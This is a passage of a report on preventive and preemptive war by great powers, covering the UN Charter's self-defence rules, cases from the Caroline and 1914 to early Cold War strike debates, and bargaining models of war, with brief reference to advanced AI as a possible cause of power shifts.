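# Preventive and Preemptive War by Great Powers, the Law on the Use of Force, and Advanced AI

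## Preemptive war, preventive war and the law on the use of force

A state starts a preventive war to keep a rival that is not about to attack from becoming more dangerous later. It starts a preemptive war because it believes an enemy is about to attack and wants to strike first. Great powers have given both reasons, often without distinguishing them, for wars and strikes from Germany's war of 1914 to the American and Israeli attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026, and they have usually added that their survival was at stake. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether self-defence can begin before the attack does, and the debate has recently extended to artificial intelligence. Some strategists expect that a lead in AI could one day leave every other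 state unable to resist, and a government that believed its rival could gain such a lead would have the classic motive for preventive war.

*Striking First* (2006), a study by the American research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, distinguishes the two kinds of attack by motive. A preemptive attacker wants to strike first rather than second, while a preventive attacker wants to fight now rather than in a few years, usually because it expects the military balance to shift towards its enemy. RAND's examples of prevention are Israel's raid on the Iraqi nuclear reactor at Osirak in 1981 and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Its model case of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt on 5 June 1967, which opened the Six-Day War and destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. In the weeks before the attack, Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, sent away the UN peacekeepers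 there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships.

International law textbooks usually present Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as the classic case of justifiable preemption, according to History News Network, a website where historians comment on public affairs. Some scholars instead call the attack preventive, and one has argued that Israel faced no overwhelming threat to its survival. Others prefer the word "interceptive", arguing that none of Egypt's steps was an armed attack by itself, but that together they showed Egypt was intent on one. If even the clearest example is this disputed, there can't be many clear ones, and RAND describes preemptive attacks as quite rare. Israel had grounds to consider another in October 1973 but decided against it because it judged that the political damage from striking first would outweigh the military gain.

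RAND treats preemption and prevention as two ends of a continuum, which is probably how governments think about them, but the law has to draw a line somewhere between the two. RAND reports that international law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence and usually rejects preventive ones, though lawyers disagree about this more than RAND's summary suggests.

### The Charter's rule and the veto

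Until the early twentieth century, international law left states free to go to war, so a plea of self-defence was more political than legal. *Article 51* (Nolte and Randelzhofer, 2012), a chapter in a standard commentary on the UN Charter, traces how that freedom shrank. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 banned war except in self-defence. Article 2(4) of the Charter went further by banning the threat or use of force against any state's territory or political independence, whether or not anyone calls it a war.

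The Charter leaves two ways to use force lawfully. One is through the Security Council, which decides under Article 39 whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order sanctions under Article 41 or, if it thinks sanctions inadequate, military action under Article 42. A threat to the peace can exist even if no one has attacked or planned to attack. The Charter therefore allows preventive action through the Council, and a state that fears a rival's growing strength can try to persuade the Council to act.

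The other lawful basis for using force is Article 51, which preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The defending state must immediately report its actions to the Council. Nolte and Randelzhofer stress that "armed attack" in Article 51 is narrower than "use of force" in Article 2(4), and that the International Court of Justice, the UN's own court, also reads the articles this way. A state that suffers a minor border shooting has therefore been wronged unlawfully, but it may not send its army across the frontier in reply. It can use force on its own soil, protest, and go to the Council. This is because the drafters preferred states to put up with small wrongs rather than escalate them into wars.

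All this depends heavily on the Council, and any one of five states can stop the Council from acting. Of its fifteen members, China, France, Russia (in the seat that the Charter still assigns to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent. Under Article 27, any substantive decision needs nine votes, including the concurring votes of the permanent members. In practice the Council does not treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto, so only a vote against blocks a resolution. The same article requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only when the Council is dealing with the peaceful settlement of disputes. A permanent member accused of aggression can therefore vote on whether the Council imposes sanctions or authorizes force against it.

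A permanent member of the Security Council that attacks a neighbour violates Article 2(4), as any other state would, but it can veto enforcement. If it claims to be defending itself, it can also veto the measures that would end its right to do so under Article 51. The General Assembly, where every member has one vote, may debate the matter and make recommendations, but it cannot order a state to stop.

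### The *Caroline*

Lawyers still quote a test for when a state may strike first that arose from an attack on a small steamboat, the *Caroline*. In 1837 rebels against British rule in Upper Canada, now part of Ontario, held Navy Island in the Niagara River, and American sympathisers used the boat to bring them volunteers and supplies. On the night of 29 December a force from the Canadian side crossed into American waters and drove off the crew in a raid in which an American named Amos Durfee died. The raiders then set the boat on fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls.

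The United States was officially neutral in the rebellion and objected to the raid. *The case of Alexander McLeod*, a study of the affair, records two notes in January 1838 in which the American secretary of state, John Forsyth, asked the British minister in Washington, Henry Fox, to explain the "outrage". Fox defended the raid by saying that the *Caroline* had been engaged in piratical war against the Queen's subjects. The dispute resumed when New York put Alexander McLeod, a Canadian sheriff, on trial for the killing. Daniel Webster, by then secretary of state, told Fox that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that its men had done nothing unreasonable or excessive after crossing the border, because an act justified by necessity must be limited by that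 necessity. Britain accepted the test and maintained that the raid had met it.

The Caroline case is an odd source for the modern rule, although Webster's wording outlasted the circumstances he wrote it for. In 1837 states could still lawfully declare war whenever they liked, so Webster was describing what a state could do to a neighbour with which it was at peace. The rebels on Navy Island were also already in arms, so the raid looks more like an attempt to cut the supply line of a present attack than to prevent a future one.

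### Norway, 1940

They came up again at Nuremberg, where the Allies tried the surviving Nazi leaders in 1945 and 1946. Germany had invaded Norway and Denmark on 9 April 1940. In the memorandum it handed over that morning, the *German Ultimatum (Memorandum) to the Norwegian and Danish Governments* (1940), Germany blamed Britain for carrying the war into neutral waters. At the trial, the defence argued that Germany had to act because the Allies were about to occupy Norway themselves.

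The claim had some basis, because the Allies had a plan to take ports and airfields in western Norway. Captured documents showed that they had settled its final form on 20 March, with a convoy due to leave England on 5 April, later put back to 8 April. In its judgment, reproduced on the French history website PHDN, the Tribunal accepted that the plan was definite. The judges quoted Webster's formula as the law on preventive action in foreign territory, then asked what the German planners had had in mind. Admiral Raeder's memorandum of October 1939 was about gaining bases and improving Germany's strategic position, and did not mention forestalling anyone. On 13 March 1940 General Jodl wrote in his diary that Hitler was "still looking for an excuse". Ten days later the naval staff recorded in its war diary that it did not expect any large British move into Norwegian waters for the time being.

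The Tribunal concluded from this that Germany had not planned the invasion of Norway to forestall an imminent Allied landing. At most, the plans might have prevented an Allied occupation "at some future date". The Tribunal thus distinguished preemption from prevention and treated prevention as unlawful. The defendants offered no excuse for the invasion of Denmark.

The defence's second argument is more relevant to this report. Many signatories of the Kellogg-Briand Pact had reserved the right to judge for themselves when self-defence was necessary, and the defence argued that this made Germany's own judgment final. The Tribunal answered that a claim of self-defence must ultimately be open to investigation and adjudication "if international law is ever to be enforced" (PHDN's text of the judgment).

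The court's reasoning about Germany rests on German documents, written by men who did not believe in the emergency that their lawyers later described. That reasoning doesn't depend on the court's impartiality, which one can fairly question. The winners set up the court, and it had power to try only leaders who had served the Axis, so nobody had to answer for the Allied plan to occupy ports in a neutral country.

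### Three readings of Article 51

The Charter does not mention imminent attacks, and governments and lawyers have filled the silence in three ways.

On the strictest reading, "if an armed attack occurs" means that a state has no right of self-defence until an armed attack occurs. The best argument for this reading is that nobody can objectively measure how close an attack is, so a right to anticipate one leaves the decision to the state that wants to strike, and abuse is easy to foresee. Nolte and Randelzhofer report that most state practice supported this reading for much of the Charter's history, and in its *Nicaragua* judgment the International Court treated an armed attack as an indispensable condition of self-defence. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of some 120 mostly developing countries, relied on the Court's case law when it objected to a looser formula in the mid-2000s. India has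 also long favoured a narrow reading. The drawback is that a government may have to hold back even as it watches an enemy fuel its missiles.

This drawback is the argument for allowing self-defence against an imminent attack. Older supporters argued that Article 51, by calling the right of self-defence "inherent", merely confirmed a right that existed before 1945 and included the *Caroline* test. Nolte and Randelzhofer find this hard to reconcile with the text and rely instead on the rule's purpose, which is to protect states from aggression. They argue that the rule should leave room to stop attacks that do irreversible harm in their first minutes, since these can only be stopped beforehand. They report that many authors, perhaps most, now accept a narrow right of this kind. The High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, a group of experts convened by the UN, also accepted it. The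 panel wrote in 2004 that a state may act against an imminent threat if nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate. This is the formula that the Non-Aligned Movement objected to. The International Court has avoided the question. In a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda, it spoke critically of force for "essentially preventative" security needs, but noted that neither side had raised the issue of an imminent attack.

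The widest of the three readings interprets "imminent" through the "last window of opportunity" test. A state may strike when its enemy has resolved to attack and waiting any longer would lose the last chance of an effective defence, even if the attack itself is weeks or months away. Michael Schmitt, an American professor of international law, advocated the test in *Preemptive Strategies in International Law* (2003). He says in *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense*, a post on Articles of War, the blog of a research institute at West Point, that the United States adopted it well over a decade ago. The Bethlehem principles, which Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published in 2012, point in a similar direction for attacks by armed groups such as terrorist organisations. Under them, imminence depends on several circumstances together, including the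 likelihood and scale of the attack and whether there will be a better chance to stop it.

The test rests on a serious argument, which is that self-defence is meant to defend, so its use should depend on whether the defence can still work, and how soon the attack will come is only a rough guide to that. Webster could assume that an army has to gather before it marches, but a terrorist cell or a hidden missile gives no such warning. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 made the same observation in support of a much broader doctrine.

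The test lacks the agreement of other states. Nolte and Randelzhofer explain that a new interpretation of Article 51 needs general acceptance or established practice, and that a few incidents and assertions do not suffice even when nobody objects loudly. *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025), a reply to Schmitt on the international law blog Opinio Juris, counts at most four states that have explicitly called the test lawful and 120 that have explicitly rejected it. Much of the 120 comes from joint declarations of the Non-Aligned Movement, which are weaker evidence of legal conviction than a considered statement by each government, and around seventy UN members have not explicitly taken either position. But those who want to change the rule need to show broad support, and four states is very few. Critics of the Bethlehem principles similarly complained that the principles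 substitute the legal opinions of powerful states for the practice of all states.

None of the three readings contains a separate right to fight for survival. Jyoti Singh, a lawyer in Delhi, points out in Hindustan Times' *Lowering the threshold for the legal ‘use of force’* that the International Court acknowledged every state's basic right to survive in a 1996 opinion, but kept that right inside Article 51, with all its conditions. In the same opinion, however, the judges could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in self-defence when its very survival was at stake.

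### Necessity, proportionality and an invented case

On any reading, self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Necessity concerns whether a particular use of force is needed to stop the attack, and proportionality concerns how far that force may go. Nolte and Randelzhofer illustrate both requirements with the *Oil Platforms* case, which Iran brought after American forces attacked its platforms in the Persian Gulf. The Court used necessity to assess whether a platform was a proper target for self-defence, and proportionality to compare the whole American operation with the attack that prompted it. The Court called the standard "strict and objective" and left the defending state no margin of discretion.

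Proportionality allows a defender to use more force than the attacker did, and to pursue the attacker's troops across the border, if that is necessary to end the attack. The defender may not strike mainly to punish the attacker or teach it a lesson. These limits are harder to apply when the defender strikes first, because it must then fit its force to an attack it has only predicted from its own intelligence.

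Suppose Arland decides in March to invade its neighbour Belmark in October, across the river that divides them, and Belmark's spies obtain the minutes of the meeting. The invasion depends on bridging equipment in a few depots, which Belmark's aircraft can reach only until the end of June, when new air defences will protect them. On the night of 9 October, the bridging columns are at the riverbank with orders to cross at dawn. Belmark's guns could wreck some of them, though probably not enough to save the country. At dawn, Arland begins shelling Belmark.

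If Belmark bombs the depots in June, only the last-window test can excuse it. Arland's attack is more than three months off, so under the other two readings Belmark still has time to go to the Security Council, call in allies or publish the minutes. If Belmark waits and opens fire on the night of 9 October, the imminence reading allows that too, but under the strict reading Belmark must wait for the first shell. Even under the last-window test, the June raid would have to be limited to what the danger requires, so Belmark might destroy bridging equipment but could not march on Arland's capital. Belmark would also need to explain convincingly why diplomacy could not have worked in the time available.

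Without the minutes, Belmark would know only that an unfriendly neighbour owns a lot of bridges and will soon be harder to attack. A June raid on that basis would be a preventive attack and would fail all three tests, even the widest. The legality of the raid can therefore depend on a single document that nobody outside Belmark's government has seen.

### Who judges

Belmark's government decides first, since nobody else could decide in time, and any review comes afterwards. The duty to report to the Council at least produces a record, and the International Court has said that failing to report may suggest that a state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence. Nolte and Randelzhofer would go much further. They would place a heavy burden of proof on any state that claims to have pre-empted an imminent attack, and where no court has jurisdiction they would require it to put credible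 evidence before the Council and the General Assembly. That standard is sound but hard to enforce. The Nuremberg judges convicted leaders who had already lost a war. The Court can hear a case only when both states have accepted its jurisdiction, the Assembly can only recommend, and in the Council a permanent member can veto a finding against itself.

Nolte and Randelzhofer also observe that nuclear powers can safely respect the limits on striking first as long as each could survive a first strike and still retaliate. If a state lost that ability, the limits would not change, but the two commentators expect that states would be less likely to comply with them.

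## Germany in 1914 and the reasoning behind preventive war

In the summer of 1914, Germany's leaders believed that they had the best army in Europe and that Russia would overtake it within about three years. Russia's parliament had just approved the Great Programme, which would add nearly half a million men to the peacetime army by 1917. French loans were also paying for new railways in western Russia. The railways worried German planners because Russia's army was already huge but was held back by the weeks it needed to reach the frontier.

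France and Russia had been allies since the 1890s, so Germany had to expect a war on two fronts. Its answer was the Schlieffen Plan, named after Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the general staff until 1906. The original version assumed that Germany would have Austro-Hungarian and Italian help against an isolated France, according to *Echoes of the Great War Resonate a Century Later* (2014), an analysis by the commercial risk consultancy RANE. By 1914 Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke, also had to reckon with Russia and could count only on a distracted Austria-Hungary. He planned to send most of the army through neutral Belgium, defeat France in about six weeks, and then move the troops east by rail before the Russians were ready.

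Germany also had economic reasons to hurry. The American Interest's *The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (2014) explains that Germany lacked the resources for a long war, especially if Britain joined France and Russia. Every railway line that Russia built towards the frontier therefore shortened the time in which German planners thought they could win. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, later recalled that Moltke had told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, and that Moltke saw no alternative to a preventive war while Germany could still win one.

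Jagow made the same forecast on 18 July in a letter to Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London. He wrote that in a few years Russia would have its troop numbers, Baltic fleet and strategic railways in place, while Germany's alliance grew weaker. He added that he did not want a preventive war but that Germany should not shrink from a fight if one came, and historians still disagree about how to interpret those two statements together.

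### The July crisis

A Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June. Austria-Hungary decided to crush Serbia, and in the first week of July Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support even if Russia intervened. Almost nothing happened in public for more than two weeks. On 23 July, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum and 48 hours to answer it.

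The later deadlines were shorter. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and the next day Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop and France eighteen hours to say whether it would stay neutral. On 2 August Germany gave Belgium twelve hours to agree to let the German army through. A telegram between capitals could take several hours to send, decode and deliver, so much of a deadline might pass before a foreign minister knew what the message said. Mediation needed days, and the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was still proposing a conference of ambassadors in the last week of July.

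The generals were in a hurry because armies mobilised by rail. If Russia mobilised and Germany didn't, Germany would lose the head start its whole plan depended on. Russia could call up its army and keep it behind the frontier for weeks while diplomats talked, but Germany's plan required troops to attack the Belgian fortress of Liège within days of mobilising. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg worried that other governments had not understood this. He told his assistant that France and Britain might back Russia without believing "that for us mobilization means war".

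That remark comes from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the article behind much of the modern theory of preventive war. Fearon uses the July crisis to show why governments misjudged each other even though they were in constant contact. On 21 July Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. Russia meant the warning, but it would have had reason to say the same thing if it were bluffing, so the warning changed few minds in Berlin. Jagow had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

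Bethmann Hollweg avoided asking London directly what it would do in a war. A frank question would have revealed how far Germany was backing Austria-Hungary and made Germany look like the aggressor, which could have cost him British goodwill and the support of the Social Democrats at home. He pretended to go along with Grey's conference instead, and Fearon suggests that Grey may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, after Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia.

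On 1 August 1914, a telegram from Lichnowsky seemed to say that Britain would keep France out of the war if Germany attacked only Russia, so the Kaiser told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The general staff had stopped updating its plan for a war in the east alone in 1913. Later that evening the British government made clear that it had offered nothing of the kind, and the attack in the west went ahead. General von Staab, a railway specialist on the general staff, later wrote a book to show that the army could have turned east after all. Even if he was right, the Kaiser had no current plan for doing so that evening.

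### Necessity and Belgium

States were still legally free to go to war in 1914, so Germany needed no legal excuse for fighting Russia or France. It did need one for invading Belgium, because Prussia had signed the 1839 treaty that guaranteed Belgian neutrality. In its ultimatum to Belgium, Germany claimed to have reliable information that French troops were about to march through the country, and said that self-defence required it to act first. Germany therefore justified the invasion as preemption against France, although it had planned to cross Belgium years earlier and for a different reason.

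Bethmann Hollweg was more candid two days later, when he told the German parliament that the country was acting out of necessity and that "necessity knows no law". He admitted that the invasion broke international law and promised to repair the wrong once Germany had reached its military aims. He said that France could wait but Germany could not. His argument was a clear statement of the claim that a state may override any rule when its survival is at stake.

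Other states didn't accept the plea. Germany had expected a short war and hoped Britain would stay neutral, but Britain declared war on 4 August, citing the 1839 treaty. Italy was formally Germany's ally but stayed out on the ground that the alliance covered only defensive wars.

The war lasted more than four years and killed some ten million people. The Russian monarchy fell in March 1917, the year the Great Programme was due to finish, and Germany forced a harsh peace on Russia the following spring. Germany had defeated the rival whose growth it feared, but it then lost the war in the west and its own monarchy. Any settlement Germany might have reached with a stronger Russia in 1917 would very likely have done it less harm than the war did.

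### Was prevention the main motive?

After leaving office, Bethmann Hollweg told the politician Conrad Haussmann that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", because the generals had said that Germany could still fight without losing in 1914 but not two years later. His account is strong evidence of the advice he received but weaker evidence of his motives, since by 1918 he had good reason to say that the generals had left him no choice.

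The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders wanted to dominate Europe and used the July crisis to bring about the war that would let them. He agreed that they hoped to beat their enemies before those enemies became too strong, but rejected the idea that they acted out of fear. The American political scientist Dale Copeland saw fear of decline as the main cause. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), he argued that Germany was at the height of its military power, expected Russia to overtake it, and deliberately brought on a great war while making Russia look like the attacker.

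Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) treats the search for a single culprit as a mistake. Clark followed decisions in Belgrade, Vienna, St Petersburg and Paris as closely as those in Berlin, and found that the governments took large risks with little idea of how the others would respond. Jack Levy and William Mulligan asked why Russia, the target of the supposed preventive war, did not back down. A state growing stronger should want to postpone a fight, so Russia had a strong reason to give way in 1914 and wait for 1917. It stood firm because it had already backed down in the Balkans in 1909, and its ministers feared that another retreat would end its influence there.

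Fearon, drawing on earlier work by Levy, raises a difficulty for Copeland's account. At the start of the crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would let Austria-Hungary act against Serbia. A government set on a preventive war would have been disappointed if Russia had done so. Copeland can reply that Germany's gestures towards peace were for show, and some were. The Italian historian Luigi Albertini, whom Fearon quotes, concluded that on 27 July Bethmann Hollweg only wanted to "throw dust in the eyes of Grey". But a chancellor who wanted a diplomatic victory, and was willing to risk war for it, would have hidden his intentions in the same way.

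On the more cautious reading, which is probably right, fear of Russia's growth made Berlin much more willing to risk war, and miscalculation explains much of the rest. Dong Sun Lee, a political scientist who compares 1914 with earlier shifts of power that passed peacefully, adds that the Schlieffen Plan affected both Germany's preventive motive and the chances for diplomacy. A general staff that believed in a quick victory could see war as a remedy for decline, but it would have found war much harder to recommend if it had foreseen four years in the trenches.

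### The commitment problem

Prevention follows from what Levy, in *Preventive War*, calls "better-now-than-later logic". But war harms both sides. If Germany and Russia could both foresee roughly how a war would go, they should have been able to agree on a division of influence that reflected their strength and spared them the fighting. Fearon argued that such a deal almost always exists, so a theory of war has to explain why governments fail to reach it, which better-now-than-later logic alone does not do.

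He found two main reasons why rational governments might go to war. One is that governments have private information about their strength and resolve and reasons to misrepresent it, as in Jagow's remark about blustering. The other is the commitment problem. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and a declining state would like to accept, because both would prefer that to war. But as *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains, nobody can enforce the promise once the rising state is stronger, so the declining state may fight while it still can.

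In 1914 Russia might have offered to limit its pressure in the Balkans so that it didn't endanger Austria-Hungary. Fearon thinks such an offer wasn't worth making because it would have been so obviously unenforceable. By 1917 Austria-Hungary would have had to tolerate a more assertive Russia regardless of any agreement, and Russia would have been tempted to take advantage of that even if it didn't want to conquer anyone.

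In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears that the rival will attack it later. If he is right, the typical preventive war has very little to do with self-defence, though governments often describe it that way, because the attack that would justify self-defence might never have come.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gave the argument a more general form. In its model, two actors share a stream of benefits and cannot bind themselves to future divisions of it. Either can use force at any time to secure an expected share, but force destroys part of the stream. The actor that is weak today can offer its opponent only what exists today plus what it can credibly promise for later. It cannot credibly promise to accept less than it could win by fighting once it is strong. If the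 total offer is worth less than the opponent could get by fighting now, the opponent fights. Powell showed that this happens when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by keeping the peace.

One reason to take this seriously is that uncertainty alone explains some wars poorly. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939. If uncertainty had been the problem, Britain should have become more willing to settle as it learned what Hitler wanted. Instead, it became more willing to fight, because it had learned that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy him.

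### A worked example

Suppose two states share a prize that yields 1 a year. Each values next year's income at δ = 0.9 of this year's, so the prize is worth 10 (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). The winner of a war takes the whole prize permanently. The declining state has a chance p = 0.6 of winning a war now. Next year that chance will fall by s = 0.2 to 0.4 and stay there. War reduces its payoff by C = 3. The rising state makes the offers on how to divide the prize.

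If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3. If it waits a year, a war will be worth only 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1, and the rival will then offer it a peace worth exactly 1, since that is enough to stop it from fighting. The rival can also make concessions this year, but it can give up no more than this year's whole prize, which is worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, which is less than 3, so the declining state fights now.

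The same comparison in symbols is a rearrangement of Fearon's own condition. The declining state fights when

p + δs/(1 − δ) − 1 > (1 − δ)C

With these numbers, the left side is 0.6 + 1.8 − 1 = 1.4 and the right side is 0.3. To prevent the war, the rival would have to hand over 2.1 this year, but the prize yields only 1.

If the same fall of 0.2 comes in twenty yearly steps of 0.01, the left side for the first step is 0.6 + 0.09 − 1 = −0.31. This is below 0.3, so a deal is possible. The rival needs to give the declining state only 0.39 of this year's prize, and a little less each year after that. The declining state ends up just as weak as before, but it never loses more in one year than the rival can make up for. With these numbers, the rival can make up for a fall of up to about 0.078 in a single year, so three equal steps would also be enough.

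The cost of war also matters. If the sudden fall stays at 0.2 but C rises to 20, the comparison becomes 1.4 against 2 and a deal is possible again, because the war would cost twice what the whole prize is worth. The formula overstates how high the cost must be to restrain the declining state. It is exact here only up to C = 4, because above that it allows the rival to leave the declining state with less than nothing. If the worst possible peace leaves it with nothing, the declining state no longer chooses war once the cost reaches 5, rather than 14 as the formula implies.

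Powell instead measures the damage from war as the share of the prize it destroys, and reaches the same conclusion. For very patient states in his version, a war that destroys a tenth of the prize is worth fighting if it prevents their chance of winning from falling by more than about 0.11. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the fall has to exceed 0.25, and if it destroys half, no fall is large enough.

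A shift in power is most dangerous when it is fast and the declining state expects to suffer little in a war to stop it. German leaders in 1914 thought both conditions held. As far as anyone can tell, they were roughly right about how fast Russia was growing, but they were very wrong about how much the war would hurt Germany. The argument is less reassuring because it depends on the losses leaders expect, and the prospect of a ruinous war won't deter a government that expects to be in Paris in six weeks.

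The model also leaves out a lot. It assumes that:

- both states know all the numbers and agree on them;
- each state acts as a single decision-maker that cares only about average results, so that a small chance of destruction carries no extra weight;
- the fall in power is certain, happens on a known date, and is nobody's choice;
- a war is decisive, and no ally or other outsider takes part.

None of these was true of Europe in 1914. Germany's leaders could not be sure what Britain would do, and the war they started took four years to decide. The model helps show which changes would make a deal harder to reach, but it should not be used to estimate the probability of war.

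In Fearon's model, the rising state can have a reason to limit its new strength or give some of it away, because that may save it from attack. He sees the old diplomatic practice of "compensation" as an example. When one power gained territory, it was expected to let the others gain some too, which kept the balance from shifting too far at once, but railways and recruits are harder to share than territory. People who think about advanced AI have noticed the same difficulty, and the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument directly to AI.

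### First strikes and strategic ground

Preemptive wars can arise from the same problem. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. Fearon shows that peace between states cannot hold without outside enforcement if striking first rather than second improves the chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war to both sides.

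Powell points out that this is also a power shift, because a state that keeps negotiating weakens itself by giving its opponent the chance to strike first. The shift takes hours or days instead of years, which helps explain why short deadlines are so dangerous.

Fearon doubts, however, that first-strike advantages alone have caused many wars. Europe's governments had the same weapons and railways before July 1914 and had stayed at peace. First-strike advantages became a concern only late in the crisis, and even then governments had to weigh them against the political harm of looking like the aggressor. He thinks these advantages contributed to the war by leaving less room for a deal, so that a few costly signals were enough to commit both sides to fighting.

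A concession can also shift power if it gives up a source of strength. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. Powell finds that such bargaining breaks down only if a single concession greatly increases the other side's chance of winning a war, so a state that can make small concessions can usually go on bargaining.

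### How often such wars happen

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". Fearon cites Levy's more sceptical view that preventive considerations rarely cause a war by themselves. Nearly every government that starts a war can point to some way waiting would have made things worse, so a historian who looks for a preventive motive will usually find one.

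Preemptive wars are easier to count than preventive wars because the attacker must have expected an attack soon. In 1995, the American political scientist Dan Reiter found that only three of the 67 wars between states since 1816 began mainly for this reason: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. His inclusion of the First World War is open to dispute because much of the German evidence concerns 1917 and little of it concerns an attack expected in August 1914.

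Lindley's *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (2006) counted both kinds together and found a much higher figure. Of 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars, 19 to 33 per cent were preemptive or preventive, depending on the coding rules, and the best estimate was 29 per cent. The share was 15 to 18 per cent in the years up to 1900 and rose to 30 to 39 per cent after 1945. Lindley's total is compatible with Reiter's if most of these wars were preventive. But the ranges are wide because the count depends on how a researcher classifies mixed motives, and the rise since 1945 could partly reflect better records of what governments were thinking.

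Counts like these also leave out every shift in power that ended without a war. The United States overtook Britain around 1900, for example, and Britain didn't attack it. To learn whether power shifts make war more likely, researchers have to compare the shifts that led to war with those that did not. They also need to know how leaders at the time expected the balance of power to change, and not only how strong each country was, because the theory is about expected future strength.

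In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast each state's power and used it to estimate the state's future chance of winning a war against another. They found that when a state's expected future chance of winning rose, the other state became more likely to start a war against it. This is better evidence for the theory of preventive war than a list of cases, although the forecasts are the researchers' own and may differ from what a particular cabinet feared. War between any two states is also so rare that the risk can rise a good deal and remain small.

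Some shifts in power are harder to predict than the growth of an army over three years. *Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* (2022) modelled shifts that may or may not happen, and found that less likely but more extreme ones are the most dangerous. It also found that war becomes more likely when governments pay higher interest on their debt, and supported this with data on pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992. The finding about extreme shifts comes from the model, so it gives a reason to worry about unlikely shifts but does not measure how often they cause wars.

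Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that large, rapid shifts in power usually result from a state's decision to invest in weapons, questioning the assumption that states have no control over such shifts. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, Monteiro's summary of the argument, describes a formal model in which peace always holds if everyone can see the decision to invest. In the model, a state does not begin a dangerous weapons programme if it knows its rival would attack to stop it.

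If a state can hide a weapons programme, it may be tempted to build the weapons in secret and present its rivals with the result. The rivals know this, so they may attack on ambiguous evidence, and sometimes they will attack a state that was building nothing. In the model, this mistake becomes more likely as preventive war becomes more effective, because a government that can easily destroy a suspected programme has less reason to wait for proof that it exists.

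## Preventive strikes that the United States and the Soviet Union considered, 1945–1969

In 1945 only the United States had the atomic bomb, but its planners expected the Soviet Union to build one too. Like the German generals of 1914, they faced a rival they expected to grow stronger. The commitment problem implies a risk of war in this situation, because the Soviet Union could not credibly promise how it would act once it had the bomb. The United States nevertheless did not start a war with the Soviet Union. The United States also considered bombing Cuba in 1962 and China in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered bombing China in 1969, but neither did so.

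A government can decide against a preventive strike because it fears retaliation, doubts that the strike would work, does not know where the targets are, or thinks the attack immoral or illegal. Historians disagree about how much each reason mattered, partly because officials usually had several.

### The atomic monopoly

The first proposals came within weeks of Japan's surrender. In September 1945 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, endorsed a memorandum that called for military action abroad to "anticipate and prevent" an attack if an enemy seemed to be preparing one. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, told Congress in January 1946 that either the world must make an enforceable agreement to outlaw atomic weapons or the United States and its allies must be the only ones to have them. A board of generals and admirals that watched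 the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Atoll urged Congress to reconsider what counted as an act of aggression, so that American forces could strike before an enemy did.

RAND describes the open advocates of preventive war as a small minority. Gian Gentile, an American military historian, finds that the idea was widespread among postwar planners, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of striking first. Both accounts can be right, since an officer might plan for something he would not recommend in public. Some civilians spoke more openly. Winston Churchill, then out of office, was among the most hawkish, while the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to use its monopoly to make Moscow accept international control of atomic weapons, even at the risk of war. Henry Stimson, who had been secretary of war when the United States bombed Hiroshima,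 called talk of preventive war "worse than nonsense".

For several years after the war, the United States could not have done much with a preventive strike on the Soviet Union. It had two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, thirteen in July 1947 and fifty a year later. In December 1946 it had only thirty bombers able to carry them, and many Soviet targets were so distant that the crews could not have flown home. Planners had prewar maps and whatever the Germans had collected during the war to help them find the targets.

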